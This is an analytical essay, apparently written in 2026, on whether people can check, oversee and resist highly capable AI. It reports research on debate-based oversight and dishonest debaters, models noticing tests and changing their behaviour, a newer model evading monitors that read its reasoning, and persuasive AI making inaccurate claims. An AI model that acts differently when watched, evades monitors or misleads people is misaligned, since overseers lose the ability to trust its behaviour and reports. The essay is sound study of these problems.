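A specification can easily be too weak. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI could prove that it does. To exclude such a program, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in. A person who can't write a sorting program could still notice the omission, but spotting the same kind of omission in a banking system's specification is much harder.

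Claude's proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor found in few laptops or phones, and running in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A proof that an image decoder never crashes doesn't guarantee that it shows the right picture.

Bugs can also occur outside the part of a system that a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how somebody used Claude to test a program that had been proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs in places the proofs did not cover. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a firm that sells verification services, but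 the sorting example suggests that they are right. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even a careful designer can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

Even when each check is easy, there can be too many for people to do. By 22 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source projects, and outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By 2 November the total had reached 37,966, including flaws found by other Claude models, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376. They confirmed 94.2% of these, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), so the models' reports are usually correct. Reviewers have covered a larger share of the reports than in May, but the number left unreviewed has grown from 21,119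 to 31,590. Another AI could review the rest, but then people would have to decide whether to trust that AI.

### When the answer key is wrong

Judging becomes much harder when the AI knows more than the people who mark its answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on theoretical physics. They collected 50 unpublished research problems from 32 specialist physicists. Each problem has a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The researchers doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

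OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

If the researchers had trusted their answer key, they would have recorded the AI's better answers as mistakes. But once the specialists knew which answers were in dispute, they recognised the correct ones, so checking an answer was still easier than finding it. This method only catches errors that lead to a disagreement. If Astra and a specialist had both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them.

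The mistakes that remain also become harder to spot as models improve. The weaker models in the study made some errors that an expert would have noticed immediately, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one case it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the different data given in the question. A reader who checked the answer against that paper might well have accepted it.

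A computer could check the answers to all 50 problems against a number, but there is no such check for choosing which problem is worth solving. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that agents are poor at this choice and dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, though they admit they can't quantify it. If a future agent proposed a research programme that every physicist found dull, nobody could tell at first whether its judgement was worse than theirs or better.

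Much of the advice people would want from a superintelligence would be hard to test. The effects of a pension reform, for example, may take thirty years to appear, and by then they are mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened. When people cannot test the advice, they have to judge the adviser instead, which raises the difficulties Goldman describes.

### Letting AIs argue before a weaker judge

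In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Each AI would have a reason to point out the other's errors, and the judge would only need to follow these criticisms, even if they couldn't have found the errors themselves. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debates between better-informed language models could help judges answer questions about short stories. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to judges who had not read it, while software marked which of the models' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the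 debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasiveness could have made the debaters better at misleading them.

However, those judges lacked information rather than ability, since they could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to defend the right or the wrong answer. But when the judge had all the information and was only less able, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Judging a more intelligent system is more like these tasks than like answering questions about an unread story.

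A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues is closer to the situation of people who distrust what they hear. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. Overall, a debate between two AIs made them about 10% more accurate than a single AI adviser did. The improvement was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics. Debate evidently helps some distrustful people recognise a true claim, but not many.

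The size of the gap between judge and debater also matters. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if a weak but trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate but only 10% for finding a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in computer code. The rates were lower for larger gaps. These estimates come from simplified games, but they suggest that oversight that works on today's models could fail on much more capable ones.

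A dishonest AI could also win a debate by making its argument too complicated. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which one side gave a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that one of a hundred steps was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could say the same about any honest argument of that length. Researchers have since designed debate rules that avoid this in theory under certain assumptions, but their proofs concern idealised debaters and are far from showing that the rules would work in a real debate about, for example, pension reform.

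### What people cannot examine

Tests are useful only if the AI behaves the same way outside them. Some models now often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic scored the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behaviour, and in 43% of the transcripts it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This matters more than whether the model notices the test, because noticing doesn't distort the result if the model behaves as usual.

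According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in AI systems more generally. These findings weaken Goldman's best kind of evidence, because a system may behave well in tests partly because it recognises them.

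Outsiders can't test a model if its developer keeps it private. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe it would be safe to release the strongest. Withholding a dangerous model may well be the right decision, but it means that only company staff and a few invited evaluators can examine the models people most need to judge. Anthropic could also redact much of what one evaluator, METR, learned.

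Even a fully public answer may be beyond human understanding. Computers have verified the Riemann proof, but it is too long for any person to understand. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want. They said companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

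In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could comfortably check by hand. People can safely use the result without understanding why it is true, but they have to depend on the machine again whenever the question changes. If lorries get heavier, for example, an engineer who understands why a bridge is safe can work out whether it still is, without asking for a new certificate.

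### Laypeople, experts and institutions

Laypeople can judge results they can see for themselves, such as whether a car starts or a storm arrives. They can also look into who profits from a claim and whether earlier promises came true, but they mostly can't judge a technical argument.

Experts can also decide whether a specification states what people want, and recognise a correct solution that they failed to find. But their judgement is good only within their own field. Judging a plan that combined virology, finance and computer security would require experts in all three, and a mistake in how the parts fit together might be outside everyone's expertise.

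Institutions can combine these abilities and judge some things that no individual could. A drug regulator does not need to know how a medicine works if a randomised trial shows that patients who take it live longer. Surgeons could see that general anaesthesia worked, and they used it for over a century without knowing how. To judge an AI system, an institution can pay for thousands of tests, keep the questions secret, commission rival teams and, where the law allows, demand access to unreleased models.

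An inspector also needs to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, creates a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but producing it takes roughly 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). It could therefore be practical to check a random sample of replies, but not all of them. The developers can't promise that their paper, formal proof and working code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

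Trials work for decisions that people make many times and can reverse. No institution can test giving an AI permanent control of an army, because if the test failed, nobody could act on the result. People who can't tell whether such a step is safe can still see that it is irreversible and refuse it for that reason.

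## Whether individuals can stay outside AI's influence

Someone who refuses to trust AI has to keep refusing for years, while most people around them may use it. A persuasive system could change their mind, or life without AI could become too difficult. Experiments suggest that wary people can resist much of the persuasion, at least from the models tested so far. Living without AI is harder than resisting its persuasion, and it does not protect them from the AI that other people use.

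### How far a conversation moves people

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each of them. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had assumed that committed believers don't respond to evidence.

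To find the cause, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*, and removed one possible cause at a time. The effect persisted when the AI wrote replies half as long, when participants knew that it wanted to change their minds, and when they read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. These believers were evidently responding to evidence, which is reassuring as long as the evidence is sound. But Costello and other colleagues also reported in 2026 that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories.

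*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) is the largest study of political persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average AI moved opinions 9.4 points towards the side it argued for. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

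Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing 27% more persuasion than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Instructing it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. The models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that makes dozens of claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

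Researchers disagree about whether personal information about the listener makes an AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 in short online sessions. The final version, published in 2025, had 900 participants. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, tried several ways of tailoring arguments to the listener and found an average gain of only 0.43 points. Their result deserves more weight because Salvi's estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%, so an AI probably doesn't need personal information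 about people to persuade them.

### AI against professional persuaders

Until 2026 it was unclear whether AI could out-persuade people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the two in four experiments comprising 18,978 typed conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat about an unrelated topic.

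| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI conversation. Of the listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person. In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on what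 people do as well as what they think.

AI's advantage came more from speed than from eloquence. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

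Human reading speed may therefore limit this kind of persuasion. Six replies of 294 words each take a typical adult about seven minutes to read, which is half of a typical conversation in the study. A more intelligent AI couldn't make people read faster, though it could choose better claims. The 2025 experiments suggest that a model trained with ten times as much compute would be only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Better training for persuasion might add more, since one update to GPT-4o added 3.5 points without making the model larger.

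Musk's prediction that super-persuasive AI will "one-shot" people goes far beyond these results. An average shift of 13 points is large for a single conversation, but about half of the opponents still didn't support the policy. But nobody has tested a superintelligence, and these experiments can't rule out that one would find methods people haven't thought of.

### How long the effects last

AI's effect on political opinions mostly fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. People who had talked to AI about Save the Children were no more generous than others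 with a new bonus they received four and a half months later.

The 2024 conspiracy study found no such decline over two months. Perhaps a fact that disproves a conspiracy theory remains convincing once someone knows it, whereas people keep hearing opposing arguments about housing or taxes.

Real users may also talk to AI every day. If 40% of a 13-point shift survived until a similar conversation a month later, and the effects added up, monthly conversations would eventually keep a person's opinion between about 9 and 22 points from where it started. Researchers have not yet tested whether the effects add up, but a company or government that controlled a popular assistant would have many more chances to influence someone than an experimenter with a single conversation.

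### Labels and warnings

Distrust of AI does not seem to protect people automatically from its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

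Earlier studies had disagreed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their opinion after reading it, so experiments that measure opinions before and after are better evidence of persuasion.

People become more resistant when they learn what the AI is meant to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group also read the bot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim of persuading them, and moved only 6.3 points. The label probably failed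 because 98–99% of people knew they were talking to a chatbot even without one. Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not what the AI is meant to achieve.

Even a general warning helps people resist political persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and users can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the AI's effect on political opinions by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

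In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, disclosing the AI's aim made little difference, perhaps because the topics differ. On a contested political question, a wary listener can reasonably suspect that the AI has left out the other side's best arguments. But someone who believes the Moon landings were faked may have no good answer to the AI's facts, whatever its aim. Wariness appears to protect people better against one-sided advocacy than against strong evidence, which is roughly what one would want.

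Distrust seems to protect people less from an AI that agrees with them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people who used a flattering AI. Explicit warnings made them consider it less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A person who distrusts AI in general may therefore be harder to influence through a stranger's campaign bot than through an assistant that always takes their side.

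### Changing an opinion without winning trust

None of these experiments tried to persuade people who distrust AI to start relying on it, which is a different task from changing their minds about a policy. Successful persuasion can also come with lower trust. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots presented themselves as supporters of one political side and then took unexpected positions. These conversations reduced polarisation, but they left people trusting AI less than did conversations with a bot from their own side that agreed with them.

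Distrust also makes people harder to persuade in the first place, according to earlier studies that Orchinik and Rand cite. People can also refuse to talk to an AI or end the conversation early. The most determined refusers are probably missing from the data, since everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in an online study.

An AI can influence people who don't trust it. It could convince them that a data centre is good for their town, or convince their friends, who then pass on the argument in person. Someone who hears the argument from a neighbour has no warning that it came from an AI.

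### Gradual disempowerment

People who withstand persuasion may still be unable to live normally without AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without human work. If AI can do that work, the second reason no longer holds.

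About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. Businesses pay people because they need their work, and make what those people want to buy. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even a reluctant employer has to do the same or lose business. Workers then lose their wages, the ability to threaten a strike, and much of the spending power that makes a boycott effective.

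Harmful ideas have had a natural limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume content could keep such an idea alive without human followers. AI companions also offer patience and affection that many people can't easily find elsewhere. Once enough conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who avoid it can lose contact with others.

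Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run state to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

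The three changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising that lead to friendlier laws and attitudes, and these increase their profits. Remedies can shift the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

### Objections to the scenario

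Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, replies that people would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if it does, governments can tax those wages. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture. He expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people rather than everyone becoming powerless. He also sees no convincing reason why the heads of governments and AI companies would allow themselves to lose power if AI is well aligned. He adds that a slow process leaves time to respond.

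This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it offers little comfort to people with no investments. Income from capital is also less secure than a wage, because people who live on savings can't earn more if they lose them, as a worker can. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes that AI is aligned with human interests and still expects nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Only policies aimed at that ownership would then reduce inequality, such as giving everyone a share of the capital or taxing it to fund a basic income. People who refuse to use AI could keep up under such policies, but they would have to live on income from the AI they reject.

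Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that could reduce it, such as people organising against AI because they expect it to harm them. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats catastrophe as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, but doubt that this would be enough, because the pressure to adopt AI comes from many sources.

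Losing influence may not be a disaster either. Commenting on Kulveit (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett compared people's possible decline with that of the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution. Few people now regret that loss. But the aristocrats lost power mainly to other people, so the comparison is reassuring only if whoever gains power from AI also uses it well.

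### Richer with a smaller share

People can lose influence even while they get richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Imagine two groups with equal populations and equal incomes. One refuses AI and its income grows by 2% a year. The other adopts AI and grows by 10%, about as fast as China did for three decades. After t years, the refusers' share of total income is:

share = 1.02^t ÷ (1.02^t + 1.10^t)

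| Years | Refusers' income (start = 1) | Adopters' income (start = 1) | Refusers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2.59 | 32% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 6.73 | 18% |
| 40 | 2.21 | 45.26 | 5% |

After 20 years the refusers are 49% richer than when they started and can buy more clothes and better food. But their share of income has fallen from 50% to 18%, so the adopters can easily outspend them on lobbying, advertising and anything else that goes to the highest bidder.

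Land is a good example because nobody can make much more of it. If land prices rise as fast as total income, which is about 4.1 times as high after 20 years, the refusers' income buys only 36% as much land as before. Falling behind others can therefore mean being able to buy less than before. Kulveit and colleagues worry that energy and raw materials could become unaffordable in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the gap in growth. If the adopters grew by only 4% a year, the refusers would still have 40% of total income after 20 years. The example assumes that the refusers gain nothing from the adopters' success, but in practice the refusers might sell to the adopters, tax them or own shares in their companies. The refusers would also still have half the votes, so a democracy could protect them as long as votes had more influence than money.

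### Who uses AI and who refuses

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven, up from 800 million a year earlier (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). Most people still don't use OpenAI's products in a given week, though many of them use another company's AI or lack reliable internet access. Use on this scale doesn't prove that people can't stop, but it suggests that employers, schools and friends will increasingly expect everyone to have AI, much as many shops in Sweden stopped taking cash once most customers paid by card or phone.

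Some institutions have refused AI on behalf of their members. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as *Education Week* reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A school can keep AI out of its lessons and make pupils practise writing for themselves. It has much less control over what they do at home, and none over the employers who may later expect them to know how to use AI.

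Some workers have won limits on AI and automation through contracts. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, and obliged studios to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that bans fully automated port machinery until 2030. Both groups could bargain because their employers couldn't yet manage without them. The contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so a studio elsewhere can still make films with AI and compete for the same audience.

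### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known example of people who have refused much modern technology for generations. Each local church district decides what to allow according to its likely effect on family and community. Many districts forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. Some keep telephones in a hut by the road so that calls don't interrupt meals, and run workshop tools on compressed air instead of mains electricity.

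The Amish refusal of some modern technology has worked very well by their own standards. Their population has grown from around 5,000 in 1920 to about 400,000 today, because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church. Refusing a technology is much easier as a group. A person without a car is isolated in an ordinary suburb, but not among neighbours who also travel by buggy and live close enough to visit. Someone who wants to avoid AI on their own has no such community to rely on.

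The Amish also depend on outsiders to buy their furniture and food, treat them in hospitals and accommodate them in law. American law exempts many Amish from Social Security taxes, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. A less tolerant majority could have made their way of life impossible. Rising land prices in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have also pushed many Amish out of farming and into workshops, or to cheaper counties.

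### What refusal protects

Refusing AI can protect a person's habits, skills and relationships. Somebody who writes their own letters will keep that skill, and somebody who never confides in a chatbot can't become dependent on one. People who refuse AI can also keep some human services going, such as teaching and therapy, if enough of them will pay for them. Services that need many users are harder to preserve. A bank may close its last branch in a town even though a few hundred customers still want to speak to a person.

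People who refuse to use AI can't control how others use it. An employer may use it to sort job applications, including those from people who have never used a chatbot. A campaign may use it to win over undecided voters, and people who avoid AI will still live under the government those voters help elect. Avoiding chatbots also doesn't protect people's savings if criminals use AI to break into their bank.

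## Whether organised opposition can slow AI

One person who refuses to use AI has little effect on how others use it. An organised group can do more, because AI companies depend on land, electricity and legal permission that other people control. In the first half of 2026, local opponents in the United States blocked or delayed data-centre projects worth about $198 billion. They have clearly slowed construction in some places, but there is no sign yet that they have slowed the development of frontier models. The most powerful tool, a law against training such models, has not been used.

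### What AI companies need from other people

| What developers need | Who can withhold it | How pressure works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | landowners, councils, local voters | zoning rules and referendums | another town may say yes |
| Electricity | utilities, grid operators, regulators | refusing a connection or charging its full cost | companies can build their own power plants |
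| Permits | state and local agencies | moratoriums (temporary bans), water and pollution limits | developers can sue |
| Skilled staff | researchers and engineers | resignations, refusals, public warnings | rivals hire whoever leaves |
| Investment | shareholders and lenders | selling shares, demanding higher interest | profitable companies can use their own money |
| Legal permission | legislatures and courts | licences, liability, bans | opponents need a majority, and the law ends at the border |

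Staff have great influence when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They used their influence to keep the company on course, not to slow it down. A single resignation has much less effect, but it can start an argument. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), warnings from current and former employees prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a slowdown. Employees will lose this influence as AI takes over more of their work.

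Investors could slow data-centre construction by making it more expensive. Two days after the November midterms, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, was 11% below its record, according to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Investors reportedly worried that rising borrowing costs, not the protests, would slow construction.

### Slower, not stopped

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but few want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people worry about AI harming them but also expect it to lead to medical discoveries and want the United States to develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn, 55% called a slowdown a good thing.

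Other polls asked different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on the speed of development. The Blaze describes a Politico poll about a pause. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos about data centres.

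| Poll, 2026 | US adults | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 | 48% would pause development to reduce risks, 31% would continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 | people prefer slowing down, and very few would stop completely | CBS News |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly | Labow |
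| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 66% oppose new data centres in the US, 72% in their own community | The Pulse of NH |

The gap between 64% and 48% is too large to be sampling error, and most of it probably comes from the wording. Somebody who says AI is developing "too fast" might want slightly more caution or a total ban. Politico's question was more demanding and paired each policy with a reason. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the choice as one between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing to gain further benefits. People who thought AI was not yet good enough but too dangerous to keep developing had no suitable answer.

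Politico asked the same question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, so the American result is not unusual. Attitudes to competition differ more. Digi24 reports that majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind if that made development safer. But nearly half of Trump's voters think the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead is risky, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

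### From opinions to votes

People can fear AI and still vote on other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

By November, data centres at least had become an election issue. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In the Associated Press's poll, about a quarter also chose "crucial", but many more said this about corruption or the cost of living. Voters could call any number of issues crucial, so these figures don't contradict the 6% in Jain's survey, which let people choose only two issues.

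Democrats took control of Congress and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stricter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. It is hard to tell how much these positions helped them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new data-centre connections to the grid in August but lost to a Democrat who said it was a pause in name only.

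The local referendums are better evidence, since each concerned only one issue. The consultancy Redbud tracked 47 of them in 44 municipalities, and voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 referendums where counting was complete by 7 November. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Some of the restrictions are strict. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

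Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that opponents of data centres won 77% of the 265,967 votes cast in these contests. That total is about a quarter of one percent of the turnout at the 2022 midterms. The towns were also not a random sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organised.

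The industry lost in these towns despite its spending. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in exaggerating, but even a much smaller advantage would normally help. Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, a record for one donor. About $224 million went to Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost.

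These votes were mostly not about superintelligence. In a Gallup poll described in Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), opponents of data centres worried most about water and electricity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of AI and opposition to data centres as two separate movements with the same target. Some politicians are trying to unite them. Common Dreams reported that William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data-centre construction.

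Opponents' motives matter because companies can satisfy people who are worried about electricity bills by paying for grid upgrades, but not people who fear human extinction. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which a House committee approved 52 to 0 in July, would require regulators to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If this lowered other customers' bills, some opponents might stop resisting and construction could speed up.

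### How much construction opponents have stopped

In February 2026 more than 300 people packed into a room for 80 at the city hall in New Brunswick, New Jersey. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the permitted uses of a site, less than two weeks after the public learned of a plan to build one there. The project was small, but towns across the country have done the same to much larger ones.

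Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. That is nearly as much as the $156 billion that PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports for all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) shows a drop to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The number of opposition groups more than doubled to 833 in the first quarter, but had risen only to 843 at the next count. The movement may have stopped growing for a few months, or a handful of very large projects may have inflated the first-quarter total.

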